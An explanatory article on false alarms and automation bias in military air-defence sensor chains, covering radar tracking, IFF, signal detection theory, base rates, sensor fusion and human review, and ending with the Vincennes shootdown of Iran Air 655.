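# False alarms and automation bias in military sensor fusion and target detection

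## How a sensor reading becomes a decision to fire

Armed forces find most distant targets with machines such as radars, cameras and radio receivers. Computers combine the readings and label each object, and a person or the computer then decides whether to fire a weapon. This sequence of detection, tracking, identification, approval and firing is the sensor-to-shooter chain. An error at any step can lead to an attack on an airliner or to fratricide, also called friendly fire, which is an attack on one's own or allied forces.

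Air defence has used such chains the longest. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, traces their origins. Early gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Defending against the long-range bombers of the 1950s required guided missiles, which were too expensive to fire in quantity, so commanders needed a way to assign one or two to each intruder. Computers took over much of that work. The Patriot missile system, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, put part of the decision logic into the weapon itself. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a 2017 count of at least 89 armed forces operating air defence systems with some automated functions.

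Suppose, then, that a single aircraft approaches a defended ship.

### From echo to track

The ship's radar sends out pulses and registers a detection when the returning signal exceeds a threshold (Bath, 2002, *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*). In general, a threshold is the strength of evidence at which a system or person reports a target. Weather, terrain and enemy jamming can also produce signals above the threshold, causing a false alarm, which is a report of a target or threat where there is none. Labelling a friendly or civilian object as hostile is also a false alarm. If the aircraft's echo stays below the threshold, the result is a miss, a real target or threat that the system or operator fails to report. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that really are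 threats. When the base rate is low, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can have a low positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true.

The next person in the chain can hardly see either error. A miss leaves nothing on the screen, and a false detection looks like a real one because detections are "anonymous", in Bath's word, and carry little more than a position.

The computer then builds a track, the system's running record of one supposed object, with a number, position, speed and label. It first groups detections that probably come from the same object. From the group it estimates where the object is and how fast it is moving, and it projects that estimate forward to the next radar measurement. When the measurement arrives, the computer corrects the projection:

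new estimate = projected position + K × (measured position − projected position)

The gain, K, sets how far one measurement can shift the track. The projected position has a region of uncertainty around it, large enough to contain the true position with, say, 99 per cent confidence. A detection becomes a candidate for the track if its own region of uncertainty overlaps the one around the projected position.

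Assigning detections to tracks works well when aircraft are far apart. When two fly close together, the computer may assign a detection to the wrong track, which shifts the estimate and makes another mistake more likely. In the worst case, the two tracks swap aircraft. If an operator had already labeled track 1 friendly and track 2 hostile, a missile fired at track 2 would then fly toward the friendly aircraft, while the hostile one continued under a friendly label. The labels don't change during the swap, so the officer who approves the shot has no warning. Stricter grouping rules prevent some swaps but create dual tracks, in which one aircraft appears as two. Operators can often spot dual tracks because they know from other sources that only one aircraft is there, but Bath counts their resulting loss of confidence in the picture among the harms.

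### Combining sensors

No single ship can detect everything, so ships and aircraft exchange data. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one picture of what is where. According to Bath, matching a slow airborne radar's measurements to a track that also contains a fast fire-control radar's data can make a swap at least ten times less likely.

A slow radio network makes a target's position less certain. If a sensor measures every 2 seconds but the network carries an update only every 12, a distant user may have to project the track forward for 14 seconds. Bath calculates how much the region of uncertainty grows compared with a 2-second delay. It becomes about three times as large if the measurements are crude (accurate to 1,200 feet) and five times as large if they are precise (30 feet). The screen may still show a neat symbol at the projected point.

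Agreement between units can also mislead. Three ships that display the same hostile track may all be relying on one ship's label. Bath notes, as an advantage, that a radar can use a lower detection threshold once another sensor is tracking the target. This also makes the radar's agreement weaker evidence than an unprompted detection.

### Asking the aircraft who it is

The ship next sends an IFF (identification, friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly or civil aircraft's transponder answers with a code. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* describes the common American arrangement, in which the query is sent at 1030 megahertz and the reply at 1090. Pilots set the Mode 3 code by hand, and airliners also use it for air traffic control. Mode 4 is military and encrypted. Its successor, Mode 5, changes the code every few seconds instead of once a day, according to Asia Times.

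A correct transponder reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence does not prove that it is hostile. *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual, lists the tones that a gunner with a shoulder-fired missile may hear: two beeps for a positive friend, one for a possible friend, many for an unknown aircraft, and none for a malfunction. None of these signals means "enemy". A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code. Pilots also switch transponders off so that an enemy cannot locate them by their replies. For this reason, an industry source in Breaking Defense's *Just like Top Gun* (2020) wanted both "a 'lack of friendly' and a 'positive hostile'" before anyone fires.

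Mode 5 includes a last query before weapons release that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby, but ordinary faults can interfere with identification. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a joint exercise in 2013 in which the Navy's Aegis air defence system at first could not come online because the published start-up procedure for its Mode 5 equipment was wrong. Some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, the military data network, so an officer receiving a track over the link could see no friendly reply even when another unit had received one.

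Under pressure, crews may still treat a contact as hostile because it has not replied correctly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote a 1991 Navy training manual on what to do when time is short and no correct reply comes: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

### The label and the screen

A classifier, which is either a rule or a trained model, then uses the speed, position, IFF result and radio emissions to label a track or image as, for example, a "missile" or "aircraft". A since-replaced edition of *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine on air and missile threats, distinguishes positive from procedural identification. Positive identification relies on physical evidence, such as an IFF reply or a visual sighting. Under procedural identification, an aircraft that keeps to the assigned routes, heights and times counts as friendly, and one that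 breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Operators can also extend one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it, which the doctrine calls "guilt by association".

Aegis and Patriot can automatically assign identities to the objects they track. According to the doctrine, this saves work and time in a crowded sky but can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians. The doctrine also accepts that a commander facing many missiles at once may knowingly act on weaker identification, because letting one through could be worse. A false alarm may therefore result from a deliberate choice of threshold as well as from a fault.

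The display reduces all this evidence to a symbol. "Hostile" may mean a confirmed enemy type or a silent aircraft outside its corridor. According to *JP 3-01*, units may also see different identification data because their data links and displays differ.

The operator can still check the label against altitude, radio calls or airline schedules, but whether they do depends partly on how much they trust it. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for instance by reporting an airliner as hostile because its symbol is marked hostile. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gives no alert. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe a 1988 case in which the crew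 of an Aegis cruiser did not act on correct data from their own system.

Calibrated trust lies between overtrust and distrust, and it rises and falls with the system's reliability in current conditions. An operator with such trust might rely on a label over empty ocean but question the same label beneath an airline route. Hawley and colleagues therefore endorse designing for "appropriate" trust instead of greater trust, and training operators in where the system tends to fail. The next officer in line cannot easily tell whether the operator's trust was calibrated. That officer hears a person say "hostile," which sounds like a second opinion even if the operator has only read out the system's label.

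### Permission and launch

*JP 3-01* separates the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit (to prepare a weapon or send a fighter) and the authority to engage. Only the authority to engage permits firing. Under centralized control, the normal arrangement for aircraft, a missile unit must request permission to engage each track. Under decentralized control, headquarters watches and steps in only when needed. A unit that has lost all communications acts on its commander's judgement within its existing orders.

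The label also affects who must agree to fire. In the doctrine's example, missile units themselves may hold authority to engage ballistic missiles, while authority over enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or above. If the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the error can therefore remove a layer of review as well as raise the alarm. The weapon steers by the track after launch, so it can still be sent to the wrong aircraft if the track switches from one aircraft to another.

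Attacks on ground targets follow a similar chain, often over hours or days. In these attacks, the label may come from a decision-support system, software that recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts older tools, whose fixed rules give the same output for the same input, with newer ones that derive statistical patterns from large datasets. Users of the newer tools often cannot follow how an input led to a recommendation, so a wrong one is harder to catch by inspection.

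### Operating, approving and supervising

The phrase "a human in the loop" covers very different jobs. The engineer Thomas Sheridan set out ten levels of automation, which Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence. Four modes matter most for weapons, and Kahn and colleagues give examples in their descriptions of Patriot and Aegis.

| Mode | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person identifies the track and decides to fire | Manual identification on either system, with a human decision to fire |
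| Approval | The computer proposes a target; nothing fires unless a person agrees | Patriot's semi-automatic mode; Aegis "Auto SM" |
| Veto | The computer fires unless a person stops it | Patriot's automatic mode; Aegis "Auto-Special" |
| Fully automatic | The computer fires and no person can stop it | Neither system as Kahn and colleagues describe them |

A single system can use different modes for different steps. If the computer labels tracks automatically and a person approves each shot, the person decides whether to fire but has no part in the labelling on which that decision depends.

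Supervising a system also demands different things of people than operating it. An operator who builds the picture by hand knows which parts of it are doubtful, while a supervisor watches a process that usually runs correctly. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening on the display. Supervisors also lose skills they don't use, and they need those skills most when the machine has failed.

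A veto protects people only if the supervisor objects more often to wrong labels than to right ones. To do that, the supervisor needs information that the label does not contain, such as a sighting, a radio exchange or measurements from a separate sensor. A supervisor who sees only the label has to guess, and is as likely to stop a justified shot as a mistaken one. The information must also arrive before the system fires. If the system fires in ten seconds and a call to another unit takes thirty, the call cannot affect the outcome. A system that needs the supervisor's approval to fire has the same weakness, but a delay leaves the weapon unfired.

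Bode and Watts reach a similar view from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a study of five mistaken shootdowns, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They hold that operators have real control only if they understand how the system makes its targeting decisions, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinise the system's output. Both favour a treaty on autonomous weapons, and their five cases are all failures, so the cases can't show how often supervision worked. Hawley and colleagues, writing for the Army, consider automation unavoidable given the speed of modern threats, but they also conclude that supervision works only when a skilled operator stays in fairly continuous and meaningful contact with the process. The two groups disagree about whether design and training can make such supervision possible in the seconds available.

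### Kinds of evidence

Probability theory gives the share of alarms that will be true for any assumed error rates and base rate, but armed forces seldom know those figures for a coming battle. Accident investigators can reconstruct a sequence of events almost second by second, though they study only the sequences that ended badly. Operating records cover alarms over months or years but tend to omit threats that nobody noticed. Laboratory researchers can vary a machine's reliability while holding everything else constant, but their volunteers are usually in no danger and cannot kill anyone. Experiments on soldiers add professional training and experience, though the targets are still fictional. Wartime reporting covers systems that no outside researcher can test, but it often relies on anonymous sources or officials with an interest in the story. Tests of remedies come closest to measuring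 which forms of oversight reduce errors, but most take place in simulations, where crews expect something to happen.

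## What probability theory predicts about false alarms

Signal detection theory describes any observer that must decide from noisy evidence whether something is there. The observer may be a radar, a classifier or an officer at a console. Radar engineers and mathematicians developed the theory in the 1940s and early 1950s, and psychologists soon applied it to people. With a few assumed error rates, anyone can use it to calculate how many alarms will be false and how much a second sensor or a human reviewer will help.

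### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a classifier gives every track a score, and missiles tend to score higher than aircraft. On a graph, the scores form two bell curves, one for aircraft and one for missiles. The curves overlap because a jet in a fast dive can score higher than a slow missile, so a score in the middle could belong to either.

The classifier's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's spread. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the score carries no information. The threshold is the score above which the classifier reports a missile.

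With a d′ of 2, a threshold halfway between the peaks produces a false alarm for 16 per cent of aircraft and misses 16 per cent of missiles. Raising the threshold to the missile peak cuts the false alarm rate to about 2 per cent but misses half the missiles. Lowering it to the aircraft peak misses only about 2 per cent of missiles but produces a false alarm for half the aircraft. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the classifier along its curve, but reaching a higher curve requires better information, such as from a sharper sensor or a longer look.

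It is easy to mistake one kind of change for the other. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula that separates them:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a software update halves a classifier's false alarm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, while its detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent. Its d′ falls from 3.6 to 3.4. The operators hear fewer false alarms because the threshold is higher, even though the classifier has become slightly worse at telling missiles from aircraft.

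### When threats are rare

The false alarm rate is a share of the harmless objects. An officer looking at an alarm needs the positive predictive value instead, and Bayes' rule connects the two. Let p be the base rate, h the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Of all the objects in the sky, a share p × h are threats that set off an alarm, and a share (1 − p) × f are harmless objects that do. Dividing the first share by the sum of both gives:

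positive predictive value = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

The 2003 invasion of Iraq supplies realistic values for p. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). If the system detected all nine missiles and mislabelled 1 per cent of the sorties as missiles, it would produce about 410 false alarms and nine true ones, so an officer who believed every alarm would be wrong about 98 times in 100.

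| Chance of mislabelling each sortie | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 41 | 18% |
| 0.022% (1 in 4,556) | 9 | 50% |
| 0.0024% (1 in 41,000) | 1 | 90% |

Half the alarms would be true only if the system mislabelled no more than one sortie in about 4,556. The detection rate has much less effect. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, reducing detection from 100 to 90 per cent lowers the positive predictive value from 2.1 to 1.9 per cent.

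The base-rate fallacy is the belief that if a machine correctly clears 99 per cent of harmless objects, 99 per cent of its alarms must be true. The same problem arises in computer security, where the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

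A change in traffic alone can make a classifier's alarms go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. With 100 missiles and 100 aircraft, the same classifier would give 100 true alarms and one false one. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation in 2003 as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and thought this design was right for heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army had sent its batteries to Iraq expecting such attacks. The coalition soon controlled the air, and the batteries instead monitored large numbers of friendly aircraft.

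The example is much simplified, and its 1 per cent figure is an assumption. Patriot units fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, so machines and crews together wrongly engaged about one sortie in 20,000. The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives no count of wrong labels that nobody acted on.

Counting each sortie as a single chance of error is also crude. About 60 Patriot fire units were in the theatre, and the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every sortie gave 50 separate chances of error, false alarms would outnumber true ones once the error rate exceeded about one in 228,000 observations. But many sorties never came near a battery, and repeated observations of one aircraft are not separate chances, because a broken transponder affects all of them. The risk also varies between aircraft, since a fighter descending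 towards a battery looks more like a missile than a tanker circling at height does.

A monthly base rate also averages quiet days with days of attack. After a launch warning, perhaps one object in 100 overhead is a missile, so half of the 1 per cent classifier's alarms would be true. The count of nine also includes only missiles that threatened areas assigned to Patriot.

### Where to set the threshold

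Rare threats call for a high threshold and costly misses for a low one. The standard formula, which Meyer and Kuchar also give, combines them:

β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Each cost measures how much worse the error is than the correct decision about the same object. The likelihood ratio β is how many times more common a given score is among threats than among harmless objects, and the system should report a target only when that ratio exceeds β*. Reporting a target is the better choice when, given the score, the probability of a threat times the cost of missing it exceeds the probability of a harmless object times the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule turns this condition into the formula.

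For the Iraqi figures, (1 − p)/p is 4,556. If losing a friendly aircraft is exactly as bad as letting a missile through, a missile must be at least 4,556 times as likely as an aircraft to produce the evidence before anyone should act on it. A very good classifier, with a d′ of 5 and its threshold halfway between the peaks, would get 0.6 per cent of each group wrong. The formula gives the following results for 41,000 sorties and nine missiles.

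| What the threshold assumes | β* | False alarms | Missiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual base rate, equal costs | 4,556 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Actual base rate, a miss 100 times as costly | 46 | 23 | 0.4 |
| One missile for every ten aircraft, equal costs | 10 | 63 | 0.2 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold lets about two of the nine missiles through, which few commanders would accept. If a miss is 100 times as bad, nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false even at the best threshold. A run of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that somebody set the system badly.

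The last line of the table has the same costs as the first and differs only in the expected number of missiles. That mistaken expectation multiplies the false alarms by about a hundred. A crew or a programmer preparing for a missile war can make this error before the first aircraft appears, and better radar will not reveal it.

### Requiring sensors to agree

A second sensor can reduce false alarms, depending on the rule for combining the reports. An AND rule accepts a target only if all sensors report it, and an OR rule accepts it if any sensor does. Intermediate rules require some number of sensors to agree, such as two out of three.

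If the sensors err independently, an AND rule multiplies their false alarm rates and an OR rule multiplies their miss rates. Under the AND rule, a false alarm requires both sensors to be wrong about the same aircraft, but misses increase because either sensor can block a true report. Under the OR rule, the combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of the two. The table applies both rules to sensors that each detect 90 per cent of missiles and mislabel 1 per cent of aircraft.

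| Rule | False alarm rate | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Missiles reported, of nine | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 410 | 8.1 | 2% |
| Both of two (AND) | 0.01% | 4 | 7.3 | 64% |
| Either of two (OR) | 1.99% | 816 | 8.9 | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 12 | 8.7 | 42% |

The two-out-of-three rule beats the single sensor on both kinds of error, but it requires a third sensor that can see the target and a way to tell that all three are detecting the same object. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft lacked the links and track matching for this, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

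More sensors do not always help. John Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* considers an identity check on 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users. A strong test that errs once in 1,000 makes 200 mistakes. Adding a weak test that errs once in 100 raises the total to 1,100, whether users must pass both tests (an AND rule) or only one (an OR rule). This result depends on having equal numbers of impostors and genuine users. In a month with 41,000 aircraft and nine missiles, the strong test alone would give 41 false alarms. Requiring the weak test to agree would reduce that to 0.4, but one more missile would be missed about every eleven months. When threats are this rare, even a mediocre second sensor is useful under an AND rule, as long as its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

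Sensors' errors are often not independent. The chance that two sensors are both wrong is the first one's error rate times the chance that the second is wrong given that the first is. If both labels rest on the silence of one broken transponder, that second chance is 100 per cent, and the AND rule leaves all 410 false alarms in place. If only a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, the pair gives about 44 false alarms instead of four. Adding a hundred more sensors with the same weakness could not bring the number below 41.

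The right number of sensors to require therefore depends on how correlated their errors are as well as on how accurate each sensor is. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) establishes this for radio sensors. An enemy can also create shared errors on purpose. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), a thesis, studies networks in which an adversary controls some of the sensors and sends false reports to force the decision it wants.

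The extreme case of a shared error is a single report that arrives more than once. The sensor in the table is 90 times as likely to report a missile when the target is a missile (90 per cent) as when it is an aircraft (1 per cent). At a starting rate of nine missiles in 41,000 sorties, one such report raises the probability of a missile to 2 per cent. A second, independent report raises it to 64 per cent, and a third to 99 per cent. If one ship's report reaches a headquarters by three routes and is treated as three independent reports, the headquarters will be almost certain of a missile when the evidence supports a probability of only 2 per cent.

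Engineers call this "data incest" or "rumor propagation". *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes the exact solution, which is to record the information that two units already share and discount it whenever they exchange estimates. This requires tracking the origin of every item through the whole network, but a label repeated over voice radio comes with no record of its origin.

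### The operator as a second detector

An operator who reviews a machine's alarms is also a detector, with a sensitivity and a threshold. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the machine and the operator in series. The machine monitors a process and raises an alarm, and the operator then checks the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They assumed that both receive noisy evidence and that some of it is shared. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies this kind of model to an autonomous weapon, where the choice is to engage or abort.

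If nothing fires without the operator's approval, a wrong engagement needs two errors:

chance of a wrong engagement = f × (chance that the operator approves, given that the machine is wrong)

For an operator who approves every alarm, the term in brackets is 1. All 410 false alarms pass, and the human review only adds time. An operator who rejects half the alarms at random stops 205 false ones but also four or five of the nine true ones, so the share of approved targets that are real stays at 2 per cent.

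For a given mix of true and false alarms, the share of approved targets that are real depends on how much likelier the operator is to approve a true alarm than a false one. With nine true alarms and 410 false ones, that ratio must be about 46 for half the approved targets to be real. An operator who approved 92 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones would reach it, but this is a demanding standard for someone who may have a few seconds and a symbol on a screen.

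Meyer and Kuchar calculate how an ideal operator would use an imperfect alarm. The operator would apply a lower threshold when the machine raises an alarm and a higher one when it is silent. The more reliable the machine, the wider the gap between the thresholds should be. Trust is calibrated when the operator's actual gap divided by the ideal gap equals 1. If the ratio is near zero, the operator ignores the machine, and the pair performs like the operator alone. The pair performs like the machine alone when the ratio is very large, because the operator copies the machine. If the machine is weaker than the operator, too much trust can make the pair perform worse than the operator would alone.

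Even with ideal trust, an operator and machine together perform only modestly better than the better of the two alone. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach at most about 1.3. If the machine has a d′ of 2 and the operator 1, the pair can reach about 2.06, barely better than the machine alone. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. These figures assume that operator and machine have independent information, and Meyer and Kuchar expect the real benefit to be smaller because the two often share information. *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) reports an experiment that supports this expectation. The pair became less sensitive as the alarm's information overlapped more with the person's.

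A reviewer who sees the same evidence as a machine can make the same mistake without knowing what the machine decided. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs, most of them pairs of different people that commercial face-recognition software would wrongly match. The volunteers did not see the software's result, so they could not defer to it. They wrongly accepted under 10 per cent of the false matches that occur only at the software's looser settings, and over 20 per cent of those that remain at stricter ones. Stricter settings remove the false matches that are easy to spot, so the remaining ones are pairs of people who look alike.

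The volunteers also accepted 67 per cent of the genuine pairs. They were about eight times as likely to accept a genuine pair as a false one in the loosest band, and about three times as likely in the strictest. The Iraqi example requires a ratio of 46. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had picked difficult pairs and the volunteers had no training and nothing at stake. Tightening the software still reduced errors overall, since it cut false matches about a hundredfold while the reviewers' error rate rose only two or three times. But a buyer who multiplied the software's new error rate by the reviewers' old one would expect too few errors. The four programs in the study were about equally accurate, yet reviewers' error rates varied nearly twofold between them, so a buyer cannot tell from a program's accuracy alone how well people will check its matches.

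Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best detection and false alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods concluded that this setting is generally wrong for the alarm and operator together, and that the right threshold depends on how the operator monitors and how much other work the operator has.

### Minutes per alarm

A reviewer's workload is the number of alarms per hour multiplied by the minutes a proper check takes. If the 419 alarms in the Iraqi example were spread evenly over 30 days, one would come every 103 minutes, and a single officer could spend a quarter of an hour on each.

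Alarms are not spread evenly over time. If each check takes four minutes, a busy hour with 20 alarms gives the reviewer 80 minutes of work. Either five alarms wait, each check is cut to three minutes, or a second reviewer takes some of them. Alarms can also have to wait when there is enough time in the hour to check them all. At 12 alarms an hour the reviewer is busy for only 48 minutes, but if the alarms arrive at random, there is a 55 per cent chance that a new one will come in before the current check is finished.

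Shorter checks let more errors through. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of false alarms with four minutes for each, and 30 per cent with one minute. Fifteen false alarms an hour then lead to an average of 1.5 wrong approvals, and 60 an hour lead to 42. Quadrupling the alarms multiplies the errors by 28. These catch rates are invented, but there is some evidence of the effect in patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

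Sending more cases to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result in a model of people approving the actions of AI coding agents, where each request tires the reviewer a little and makes the next approval more automatic. The safest policy in the model refers only some cases to the reviewer. The study did not test this result on human reviewers. In air defence, the same reasoning is an argument against lowering a machine's detection threshold on the assumption that a person will catch the extra false alarms, because those alarms use up the time the person needs to catch them.

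Adding a second reviewer shortens the queue of alarms, but it helps meet a deadline, such as a missile's arrival, only if the two reviewers can split a single check.

### Numbers that have to come from elsewhere

These formulas do not supply real error rates, and the rates that matter are hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system mislabels fewer than one sortie in 4,556, testers would need about 13,600 consecutive sorties without a mislabelling, in conditions like those of the war in which it will be used. There is even less evidence about misses, because real attacks are rare. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas in 2003, but a system that detected only 72 per cent of missiles would have a one-in-twenty chance of detecting all nine.

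To set a threshold, the formula for β* also needs a judgement about the relative harm of a lost aircraft and a missed missile. A crew under the missile's path may make that judgement differently from the air commander whose pilots are flying home.

The theory also cannot predict how people choose their thresholds in practice. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments, some of them on military target detection, in which people moved their thresholds when the base rate or the costs changed, but by less than the formula requires. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". Participants also tended to give too little weight to good automated aids and too much to worthless ones.

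## The investigation of the USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's position, height and transponder replies during its seven minutes in the air. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with the crew's testimony. The report is usually known by the name of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements, and the three men disagreed on some points.

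### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where US warships were escorting tankers. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

That morning, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. At about 06:15 GMT, the crew of the *Vincennes*'s helicopter reported that one group of boats had fired on them. The cruiser and a frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, closed in and opened fire at 06:43. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late. Distances below are in nautical miles.

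| GMT | Flight 655 on the data tapes | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, civil code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown – assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | First warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14; a forward gun jams |
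| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | The captain's air warfare adviser tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain, William Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Late in this minute, reports of falling altitude reach Rogers |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05; two missiles leave at 06:54:22 |

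The first missile hit at 06:54:43, eight miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet. Aegis did not fire on its own; after Rogers turned the key, two operators still had to complete their steps. One had repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and the other had asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times.

### Tapes, displays and spoken reports

The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off to impact, never reached 390 knots and transmitted only one transponder code, the civil code 6760. Testimony from the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, matches the tapes on the climb and broadly on the code.

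Four large screens in front of the senior officers showed each track's symbol, course and speed, along with any tag an operator had typed. At 06:50 an operator typed the tag "F-14" beside Flight 655. The screens could not show altitude as it changed; it appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their own consoles, so nobody can establish which figures they called up.

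The report that the aircraft was "descending" is the least well documented. Crew members remembered hearing the word on internal voice circuits that are not on the list of circuits the ship was recording. Some of the crew's memories were demonstrably wrong. Several men misremembered the civil code as 6675, and several put the aircraft at about 7,800 feet near the time of launch. Fogarty traced one of these altitudes to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

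The tactical information coordinator made most of the reports of falling altitude. Three others supported him, but Crowe thought it unclear whether they had reached that view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their agreement added no evidence.

### How the airliner acquired a military code

Aegis queried aircraft automatically and matched each reply to a track. For Flight 655, it recorded only the code 6760. The identification supervisor also had a separate control box that accepted replies from one area at a time. Selecting a track set the area to the aircraft's position at that moment, but the area did not move with the aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The box was therefore still set to the airfield when it displayed 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s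 used that code.

Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode 2 reply, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. Nobody identified the aircraft. The Airbus probably did not send it, because the manufacturer had never delivered one with Mode 2 equipment. Fogarty also suggested that operators might have confused the code 1100 with the Mode 1 code of an Iranian transport plane. That plane took off as the Vincennes fired its missiles, about four minutes after the first F-14 report, so it cannot have caused the initial error.

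The civil IFF code did little to correct the misidentification, because Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes followed airline routes. The crew therefore could not treat a civil reply as proof of a civil flight. The supervisor looked for the flight in the airline schedule, which gave a departure time of 06:20.

The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings was also weak evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty's summary lists five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Crews of newly arrived ships had been told that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. The warnings on the civil frequency were addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, and Fogarty found that this wording did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship meant. He also thought the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to that frequency,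 because the pilot was climbing after takeoff and talking to two control centres.

### Why a climbing aircraft seemed to descend

The official explanation for why the testimony differed so much from the tapes is psychological. Drawing on advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The crew was under a lot of stress. The ship had turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, throwing books and equipment to the floor. According to Crist, the coordinator used every pause on the circuit to remind his superiors of the approaching aircraft, and he was reportedly yelling by the end.

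The crew's expectation had some basis, since in the previous month US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But at Bandar Abbas, ten civil flights were scheduled for 3 July, while the F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. An unknown aircraft from that runway was therefore more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. That may have changed once the gun battle began, because in April Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during fighting with the US Navy.

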